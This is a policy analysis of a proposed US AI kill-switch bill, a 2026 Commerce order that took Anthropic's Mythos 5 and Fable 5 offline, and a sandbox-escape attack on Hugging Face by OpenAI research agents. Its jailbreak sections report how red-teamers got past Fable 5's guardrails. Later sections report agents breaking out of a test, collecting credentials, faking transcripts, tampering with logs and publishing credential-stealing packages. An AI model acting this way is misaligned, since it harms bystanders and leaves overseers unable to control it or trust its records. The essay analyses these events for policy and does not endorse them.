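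The official's version is safer to rely on because it distinguishes finding a flaw from using it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The model was probably Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 had been out for only two days when Warner spoke.

All this supports the phrase "so advanced" for Mythos 5, but Anthropic put the model in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking, which is for models that still need human help to complete large operations. The upper tier is for models that can run a whole operation alone and develop new kinds of attack during it. Anthropic added the strict filters to Fable 5 anyway, because it considered the model's test results strong enough to justify them.

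### How well Fable 5's guardrails held up before release

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one kind of task, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all kinds, which makes it far more useful to a criminal. Before the release, Anthropic and several outside groups looked for both types.

Most jailbreak attempts failed or made little progress. Participants in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic put at roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task, and no universal one. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic also built an automated attacker, which got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal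 guardrails.

The public contest was a slightly easier test for the guardrails than it appears from the numbers. Participants attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with similar filters. They could not automate their attacks on a large scale or go back a step in a conversation after the filters blocked them, but a determined attacker might have been able to do both.

AISI had more success. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, and were still working on that when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

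Anthropic published these interim results on the day of the release. It said that breaking the guardrails was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which is a fair description of a long attack but overstates the difficulty of breaking them with single questions.

### What the Amazon researchers found

A report from Amazon researchers alarmed the government. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its guardrails, and the model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told senior administration officials on the evening of 11 June, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* in the newsletter keepingpacenews. The Commerce order followed a day later.

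Anthropic considered the finding minor from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening as the order, the company said the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic then spent two weeks working on the report with the government and Amazon, and gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that's right, the jailbreak gave attackers no abilities they couldn't get from a free, downloadable model like Kimi K2.7.

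Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion. The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had asked for her opinion of the Amazon paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's answers into working scripts took several manual steps, and the scripts tested whether a repair had worked.

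Moussouris saw this as everyday defensive work and argued that no filter could block it without making the model worse at repairing software. She found the jailbreak easy, as Fortune (2026) reported, but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

The ease of the jailbreak matters because guardrails that fail easily on a harmless request might also fail on a harmful one. Anthropic responds that its filters have a wide safety margin, blocking many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get through the outer part of the margin without reaching anything dangerous. In its view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June had stayed in or near that outer part. The Amazon finding fits this description, but AISI's is harder to reconcile with it because its jailbreak produced answers about exploitation and sometimes malicious actions.

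Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging such findings and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon jailbreak would probably score very low on added ability and fairly high on ease of discovery. There was no agreed scale in June, so the government and the company could read the same paper and disagree completely about how serious the finding was.

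### The open letter from security specialists

On 14 June, two days after the order, security specialists published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized it. In it, the specialists asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order, SC Media reported. Early reports counted just over 40 signatories. By 16 June there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

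The signatories argued first that defenders need these abilities, because the person who repairs a flaw must first find it and understand how an attacker would use it. They called it essential to give coders and security teams AI to fix new and old code "faster than our adversaries" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Second, they argued that the order removed little danger, because Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and Moonshot's Kimi as alternatives. They also wanted future rules to come from a public process, and companies to have time to fix a problem before the government enforces those rules.

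There is good evidence for the first argument. Krikorian wrote that Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Mythos Preview found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but their maintainers had repaired only 97. Krikorian attributes this to a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. The backlog also makes the argument less reassuring than the signatories suggest, because an attacker with a similar model could find some of the same flaws before they are repaired, although most of them are not working exploits.

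The second argument is right about what Fable 5 did for Amazon but too strong about Mythos 5. Weaker models could find nearly as many known flaws as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but they were far behind at building exploits. Anthropic's later system card for Sonnet 5 describes Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as "much less capable than Mythos 5" at hacking. If the alternatives had been as good, defenders would also have lost less when Mythos 5 and Fable 5 became unavailable.

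Stamos made a similar distinction in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He said Fable 5 could not find all the security bugs in the whole Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks. Moussouris, who signed, wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon paper. They were experts on what defenders need and what other models could do, and many used such models in their work. But they had to rely on other people's descriptions to judge how serious the finding that prompted the order was.

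### Did the abilities force the government to act?

The government had known about these abilities for at least two months. Mythos Preview was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos 5, and officials had responded by testing it and, according to Axios, using it. By June, the same kind of model was available to the public behind guardrails, and Amazon had told the White House it could bypass them. CyberScoop also attributed the order to alarm over Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5.

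Fable 5's return also suggests that ability wasn't the deciding factor. The model came back on 1 July with the same weights and one more filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware noted that the filter reroutes the request and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Fable 5 could still find the flaws in the Amazon report if a request got through. The filter also stops more harmless programming work than before, as Moussouris had predicted.

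This explanation fits Mythos 5 less well. The order covered it too, although it went only to vetted partners and had no comparable guardrails for Amazon to defeat. Axios reported that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. That worry is about both the model's raw ability and who has it, so the sponsors' sentence may be more accurate for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5.

The next sentence of the release describes Fable 5 better. In it, Lieu's office refers to a model that "has insufficient guardrails". Whether the guardrails were insufficient depends on the standard. Nobody, including Anthropic, claims that they were impossible to break, and AISI's jailbreak is the best reason to think they were too weak for a model this capable. But the available comparisons, most of them from Anthropic or testers it worked with, indicate that they were stronger than those on other public models.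 According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filters from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Fable 5's guardrails were insufficient in June, so were nearly every other developer's, though most other models were less capable of harm.

Whether the danger comes from a model's guardrails or from its abilities affects what a law should do. A developer can often fix a guardrail problem in days by changing a filter, and customers keep the model. A filter can hide a dangerous ability but leaves it in the weights, so anyone who steals them gets all of it.

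### Newer models

Mythos 5's successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, match or exceed its results across Anthropic's hacking tests. Mythos 5.1 is far better than the company's Opus 5 on almost all of them, so the gap between Anthropic's two lines of models remains.

Other models are improving quickly too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Mythos 5 within months. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter published in August, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the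 coming months" as models around the world improve.

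## The Commerce Department's order and the argument for a shutdown law

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic complied by turning both models off for everyone. In July, Rep. Ted Lieu's office treated the order and the shutdown as one step, writing that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". Tom's Hardware corrected this in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. By August, Lieu was more careful and wrote that the directive had "resulted in" the models going offline.

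The distinction affects how far the episode supports the bill. Officials needed a new law if they wanted the models shut down and had no legal power to order it, but if they only wanted to keep foreigners out, they already had a law for that and the shutdown was a side effect. The evidence about what they wanted is mixed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw the model. So officials may have wanted something close to a shutdown, at least for Fable 5.

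### From the letter to the models' return

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three days after the models' release. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it needed a license to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

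Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened before the order. Sacks says that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had shown it could get past Fable 5's guardrails, that Anthropic refused to act, and that the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that it believed the order was "a misunderstanding". Amazon had taken its finding to senior officials only the evening before, so any negotiation about it lasted less than a day.

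The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order applied to a German on a student visa in Boston but not to an American on holiday in Berlin. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because violations carried criminal penalties, the only safe way to comply that evening was to turn the models off for all customers, which Anthropic did within hours. Its other models stayed available.

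Lutnick partly lifted the order two weeks later. His second letter, dated 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick called the organizations "certain trusted partners" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*) and kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 therefore came back first despite having fewer guardrails, which makes sense only because Anthropic knew exactly who was using it.

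Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had added a filter against the technique in the Amazon report. It had also made several promises:

- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' guardrails;
- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks;
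- to supply staff and computing power for the government's own testing and research;
- to work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic presented its promises as partly an extension of work it was already doing, so it is unclear how much it gave up to get Fable 5 back. The government also kept some informal influence. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about which other partners should get Mythos 5. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

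### How an export law reached an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sensitive goods and technology that leave the country. Under the department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

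Commerce can immediately impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. June was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota.

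The difficult legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But customers don't receive the weights when they use the model, so a control on the weights alone would have barred some of Anthropic's engineers and almost no customers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might have locked out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

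Commerce could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as instructions that would help a foreign government carry out a cyberattack. On that theory, a ban on all foreign users would make sense only if Fable 5's guardrails could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on the published text and casts more doubt on that authority. Lutnick had cited a rule on military intelligence that applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order covered citizens of every foreign country. He also named no military use that the models made possible.

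The essay also finds little support for treating access as an export. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department's best argument may be that users can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. But the deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the original code from it. It's hard to see why the possibility of slow extraction should matter for an AI model if it doesn't matter for compiled software.

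The House seems to have had similar doubts. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the June order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may never have to decide whether the order was lawful.

### What Lieu infers from June

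On 18 June, more than a month before he introduced the bill, Lieu and three other House members sent Lutnick a letter about the order, which Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The other signers were Liccardo, a California Democrat, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked the department twelve questions about its legal authority, its evidence and how the models could become available again.

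In July, the sponsors offered little more on this point than the word "awkwardly" and Lieu's call for "clear authority and process". Lieu gave a fuller argument in August, writing that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". It had no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". He argued that Congress should write a procedure beforehand so that officials don't have to invent one during an emergency.

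This argument doesn't depend on whether the government was right about Fable 5, so people who completely disagree about its actions in June can both want a statute. Lieu didn't mention this advantage. If the danger was real, a clear law would have let officials act without stretching an old one. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, a clear threshold might have stopped them from overreacting.

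Lieu is right about the thresholds. Lutnick gave Anthropic no facts to respond to and no standard to meet. Another developer could not have told from the letter whether its own model might be next.

His claim about graduated options goes too far. Commerce can limit a license requirement to certain countries, users or models, and it did something similar on 26 June when it let a list of organizations back in. By Sacks's account, officials had also first tried the milder step of asking Anthropic to fix the problem. Commerce couldn't use export law to slow a model down or turn off one of its abilities, because that law controls who may receive a technology, not how it runs. So the department had some intermediate options, but the law didn't require it to try them first.

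Rozenshtein reached much the same conclusion five weeks before the bill. He called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts" and argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

Anthropic also wants a statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay earlier that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favoritism. On 12 June, the company called for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

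Amodei and Rozenshtein were mainly discussing who should decide whether a model is safe enough to be on the market, so none of this amounts to support for the Kill Switch Act. Lieu's separate bill on testing addresses that decision. The Kill Switch Act would give officials a way to stop a model after something has gone wrong.

A better test of the bill is whether it would resolve the questions Lieu put to Commerce. Several of them overlap with those Klaassen and Frazier raised in October about who should control an AI kill switch and when its use is justified.

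| Question | June order | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary signed the letter; the role of other officials is unclear | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| What must the official find first? | An unacceptable risk of a military-intelligence use | That a covered incident has occurred |
| Must officials first ask the company to fix the problem? | No | No |
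| Must they treat similar models alike? | No express requirement | No express requirement |
| What would end the restriction? | A decision by Commerce, with no published criteria | No criteria and no expiry date |
| Must they explain the order to Congress? | No report accompanied it | Yes, but with no deadline |

The draft improves on the June order in the first two rows and the last. The gap in the fifth row is the most surprising, because three of the letter's twelve questions asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access or grant a license. A company under a Homeland Security order would have to ask the same thing.

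### Does the government need another power?

Lieu expected critics to respond that the government already has the tools it needs. The events of June give that argument some support, since an official could reasonably call them a success. The government got two of the world's most capable models taken offline within hours by sending one letter. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic had a new filter and the government had promises of earlier access.

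The shutdown was partly luck, however. The order had that effect only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. AI companies now have a strong reason to build nationality checks, much as banks verify their customers' identities. A company with working checks could respond to the same order by cutting off only foreigners.

That would be a sensible outcome if the danger were a foreign spy, but it would do nothing about an agent attacking American hospitals from an American data center for an American customer, because nobody would have exported anything. The sponsors of the bill fear what a rogue model might do, whoever is using it. This gap seems a better reason for a new law than the awkwardness of the old one, because it would remain even if Congress removed every doubt about the legality of the June order.

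Other laws are not obviously a better basis for the directive than export law. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the emergency economic powers behind American sanctions, which reach further than export law in some ways. The Treasury already uses them to keep certain cloud services from Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using them to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The essay concludes that "no single regime squarely supports the directive".

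### The "power grab" objection

Other critics accept that the government lacks a clear power to shut models down and want to keep it that way. Like Lieu, they can cite the events of June. Lieu thinks those events show that officials had no proper procedure. A skeptic could argue that the officials turned off a product used by a great many people because of a finding its maker considered trivial, and that giving such officials more power is not an obvious remedy.

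The conservative version, *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), appeared the day after the bill. Its headline warns that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". Charles mostly summarizes the bill and jokes about the *Terminator* films, and he does little to justify the word "whim". The word fits the June letter better, since the draft at least requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident has happened. But the draft defines such incidents so broadly that a Secretary who wanted to find one at a large AI company probably could, and Charles's argument would have been stronger if he had said so.

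An op-ed in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, urges Congress to reject the bill, arguing that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration promoted in 1993, was designed to encrypt phone calls. The government would have held a spare key to every chip so that it could listen in with legal authorization. A researcher found a serious flaw in the design the following year, the public disliked the idea, and the project failed.

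The comparison is a useful warning against building a government demand into technology before experts have examined it. It applies less well to the bill in one important respect, because the government would have held the Clipper keys, while the draft leaves the controls with the company.

The chief executive of Hugging Face is harder to dismiss, since the company is the best-known victim of a rogue AI system. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, the executive wants mandatory public reports of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the bill, even though Lieu cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to give Homeland Security a shutdown power. The bill's reporting duty is closer to what the executive wants, but the reports would go to the government and stay largely confidential.

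### A switch in the hands of the current administration

Some critics object to who would hold the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the bill would give it to a Homeland Security Department run by the Trump administration, which has been feuding with Anthropic all year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The administration blacklisted the company from federal work and called it "radical left", and Anthropic sued.

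That history makes it hard to take the June order entirely at face value. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it online as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the danger was that Fable 5 could help attackers, officials should at least have explained why they were not restricting those models too.

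There is also evidence against a vendetta. Amazon, which raised the alarm, is a major investor in Anthropic and had no evident wish to harm it. InfoQ (2026) reported that Sacks wrote soon after the order that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general release "as soon as possible". The controls lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI also had trouble with the government and, according to Axios, complained that official reviews of one of its models were not sustainable. The public evidence fits a hurried decision by officials who already distrusted the company, which is less troubling than revenge but still worrying.

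Lieu's supporters can reply that any emergency power belongs to whoever is in office. Presidents whom half the country distrusts can also ground aircraft, and few people want to abolish that power. The bill would outlast this administration, and Homeland Security would have to give Congress its reasons for each order. From January, Lieu's party will be able to hold hearings about those reasons.

This is a fair reply, but it works better for aircraft than for AI companies. The FAA has a large technical staff, long-established standards and a small number of manufacturers that it knows well. CISA would start from nothing, with definitions broad enough to cover minor misbehavior by almost any frontier model. If every large developer eventually has a covered incident, the Secretary can choose which of them to punish, and may do so for political reasons. Homeland Security could abuse this power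 by ignoring some developers' incidents, while still citing a real incident to justify each order it issued.

Congress could keep the power and reduce that risk by adding two requirements that the draft lacks. It could require an assessment by experts outside the department, as Amodei proposed, either before an order or within a few days of one. It could also require the Secretary to explain why a similar incident at another company didn't lead to the same action.

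### Would "proportionate" orders and an appeal restrain anyone?

The draft's main limit on what an order can require is that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu described a stricter rule in August: "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The draft doesn't contain that rule, and a shutdown could be proportionate to a serious incident even if suspending a few accounts would have solved the problem. Congress could make the text match Lieu's description by requiring the least disruptive action that would work.

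An appeal gives a company limited help in the first week, because its petition to the Secretary doesn't suspend the order. The draft has no such rule for lawsuits, so the D.C. Circuit could probably use its ordinary power to suspend the order while it considers the case. The company would normally have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. A company whose main product was shut off could easily show harm, but it would have more trouble showing it was likely to win, because judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, especially when the evidence is secret.

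The bill compares well with the June order on judicial review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute, but it generally can't win by showing that officials weighed the evidence badly, which was Anthropic's main complaint. The draft bill names a court and sets a deadline. It doesn't specify how closely judges should examine the evidence, but they would presumably apply the usual test for federal agencies, which requires a reasoned explanation supported by the record. Lutnick's letter, as published, probably would not have met that test.

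So the objection that the draft's safeguards are weak is right compared with a well-designed emergency law, but not compared with what happened in June. Which comparison matters depends on whether the bill would replace the method used in June.

### One power or two

The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act would not stop a future Commerce Secretary from sending another company the same letter that Lutnick sent Anthropic. It amends only the Homeland Security Act. It gives the Commerce Secretary a consulting role and leaves the export laws as they are, and courts are reluctant to conclude that a new law has repealed an older one without saying so.

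Even if the Act became law, the Secretary might prefer to use an export letter, which requires no covered incident or report to Congress and is harder to challenge in court. The export law may also be the only one that applies when officials are worried about a jailbreak rather than a model's own behavior. An administration with both powers could choose the one with fewer conditions, which is more or less the opposite of what Lieu wants.

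This is the weakest part of his argument from June. "That episode proves my point," he wrote, but his bill would leave officials free to repeat the episode. Leaving them that power also makes the "power grab" objection harder to answer. Someone who distrusts the government would have a reason to support a bill that replaced a vague power with a defined one. Since this bill adds the defined power and keeps the vague one, that person can reasonably regard its safeguards as optional.

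A defender of the bill might expect the new procedure to become the normal one, because once Congress has written a law for shutting down AI models, judges and reporters might ask why Commerce had avoided it. That is plausible, but it relies on Commerce wanting to avoid embarrassment rather than on a legal limit.

Repealing Commerce's power over AI would go too far. The government may have good reasons to keep a foreign intelligence service from using a model that works as its developer intended, and a kill switch is the wrong tool for that. Congress could use export law to control who may use a model and the new law to stop a model that has become dangerous. It would then need to prevent Commerce from imposing a restriction on foreigners that a company can obey only by shutting the model down for everyone. In cases that are not urgent, giving companies time to build nationality checks might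 be enough.

Congress, however, has been working on the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce's authority over foreign users a firmer legal basis and, in the version Rozenshtein describes, extend it. If both that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act became law, the federal government would have two legally sound ways to cut off access to a model, but only the AI Kill Switch Act would have been designed for AI emergencies.

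### Reactions abroad

Foreign customers had no warning of the June order and no way to appeal. Axios reported that the loss of the models had weakened some allies' cyber capabilities. European politicians who already wanted to depend less on American technology cited the order to support their case. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said it showed that "the US holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Asian technology executives used the disruption to promote their own products.

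Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded with a cable to American diplomats on 16 July. Reuters obtained the cable, and The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report. Rubio told them to argue that "there is no government 'magic button'" and that "pausing narrow uses" of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, is not a kill switch. He also told them to present attempts to build rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of money. The cable didn't mention Anthropic.

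Rubio had a point about the button, since Commerce could only send a letter and rely on Anthropic to obey it. But "pausing narrow uses" poorly describes an order that barred every foreign citizen from using two models for any purpose. The cable's sales pitch for American AI infrastructure, "They build it. It's yours", also doesn't apply to a model that customers can use only through its developer's servers.

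Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathized with the safety concerns behind the order, but told Reuters that the administration's habit of using tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries made it hard to convince others of its message. Europeans feared that Washington could use their reliance on American models as an economic weapon. Kerry (2026) of the Brookings Institution argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order conflicted with the administration's own plan to export American AI, and called for a more coherent and transparent policy.

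The sponsors then introduced a bill with "Kill Switch" in its name one week after the date of Rubio's cable and one day after the press reported it, which was unfortunate timing for the diplomats. Foreign governments might still prefer the bill to what happened in June, because an order under it would depend on what a model had done and not on the nationality of its users. A hospital in Lyon would lose the model on the same terms as one in Los Angeles. But most foreign customers use models whose developers are under US jurisdiction, and the draft gives allied governments no role. The company would have to notify users of an order as far as practicable, so the hospital in Lyon should at least learn of it, but only the company could petition the Secretary to change it.

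## Whether the bill would have covered the incidents its sponsors cite

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu described the attack on Hugging Face and the June order against Anthropic's models, then wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", as well as any future incident in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails". But OpenAI had not deployed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the phrase "a deployed AI model" does not describe that attack well.

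Had the act and its rules been in force since the spring, Homeland Security could have issued an order only if the company was a covered entity, the model was covered technology and a covered incident had occurred. The Hugging Face attack might have met these conditions, depending on how a court read some loose wording, but the Anthropic case almost certainly would not have.

### Did the attack happen "outside" a test?

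The bill covers an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the episode "would fall outside the law entirely". TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) said only that it "may not itself qualify" for a shutdown order. Tom's Hardware also doubted that an identical event would trigger the emergency power.

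OpenAI has since made this reading easier for a company lawyer to defend. It wrote in its technical report on the incident that the attack occurred during "routine testing".

On the opposite reading, the test ended for legal purposes when the agents left the sandbox. The draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. One of the agents wrote that the group had "diverged" from its original task.

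The draft's wording weakens this argument. The exclusion covers red-teaming "or other structured testing", but only red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, and the draft doesn't define structured testing. Showing that OpenAI had lost control therefore proves only that the exercise was no longer red-teaming. OpenAI could reply that it was still structured testing, with set tasks and a scoring system, until staff stopped the runs.

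A Secretary would do better to rely on the word "outside", which can refer to place as well as time. If someone taking part in a fire drill breaks into the house next door, the burglary isn't part of the drill. A court might accept that argument, because the exclusion presumably exists so that companies can look for bad behavior without risking a penalty for finding it, and shielding an attack on a bystander doesn't serve that purpose. But it's uncertain how a court would rule, and a company facing fines of up to $20 million a day would have good reason to contest the argument.

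The mismatch is probably innocent. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* pointed out that the posted draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure. That timing explains the bill's text but not the press release.

The exclusion might also have the odd effect of exempting the July break-in while leaving an earlier, minor trespass at OpenAI covered. According to OpenAI, by 26 May agents in training runs had exploited a flaw in an internal package server to reach the internet. Training changes a model rather than measuring it, so this misconduct probably occurred outside structured testing.

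### Which kind of covered incident would it have been?

If the exclusion didn't apply, the Secretary would have some choice under the draft's four categories. Nobody died, and the known costs, mainly rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, are unlikely to have reached $100 million. No agent sabotaged an instruction to shut down, because nobody gave one while the attack on Hugging Face was under way.

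Concealment is a stronger basis for arguing that the bill would have covered the incidents. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reported that agents spent days trying to trick the scoring software and tried to tamper with logs. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, adds in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that some agents successfully faked their own transcripts. The scoring software probably isn't a "monitoring mechanism", but a transcript that staff use to see what an agent did could well be part of one.

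Loss of control fits best, but it requires the model to pursue an unintended goal, and OpenAI wanted its agents to solve the hacking tasks, though it objected to their methods. However, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group, which OpenAI had not intended. Bypassing the network controls might also count as altering a safety restriction without authorization, which is one of the draft's examples.

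### Would the bill reach a model nobody could buy?

OpenAI has described its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have passed the draft's $100 million computing threshold. The company hasn't published a figure.

The definition of a covered entity is a bigger obstacle. It requires $500 million in revenue in the previous year from technology offered to third parties, and OpenAI did not offer its research model to anyone. If a single model has to meet every condition, the bill would not have covered the research model.

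On that reading, the bill would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol either. LawAI gives its public release date as 9 July 2026, shortly before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, so it had no revenue in 2025. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had been out for three days when the Commerce order arrived and would be excluded for the same reason. A law that didn't cover any frontier model until the January after its release would be nearly useless, because developers replace their models every few months.

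A court would therefore have good reason to count revenue from all of a company's covered models together. OpenAI would then qualify through its commercial products. Since the definition of a covered incident doesn't require the model involved to be on sale, an order could extend to the research model. A partner at the law firm Reed Smith, interviewed for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, read the definition as aimed at frontier developers and the first businesses to build on their models. She thought Congress might clarify the wording.

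It has also been unclear which incidents the EU's AI Act covers. The Act mainly applies to models on the European market, but LawAI argues that because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, OpenAI had to report the whole incident, including the research model's role. OpenAI did tell the European AI Office about the attack. It did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why. Uncertainty about the American bill's scope could also lead companies not to report incidents.

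### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

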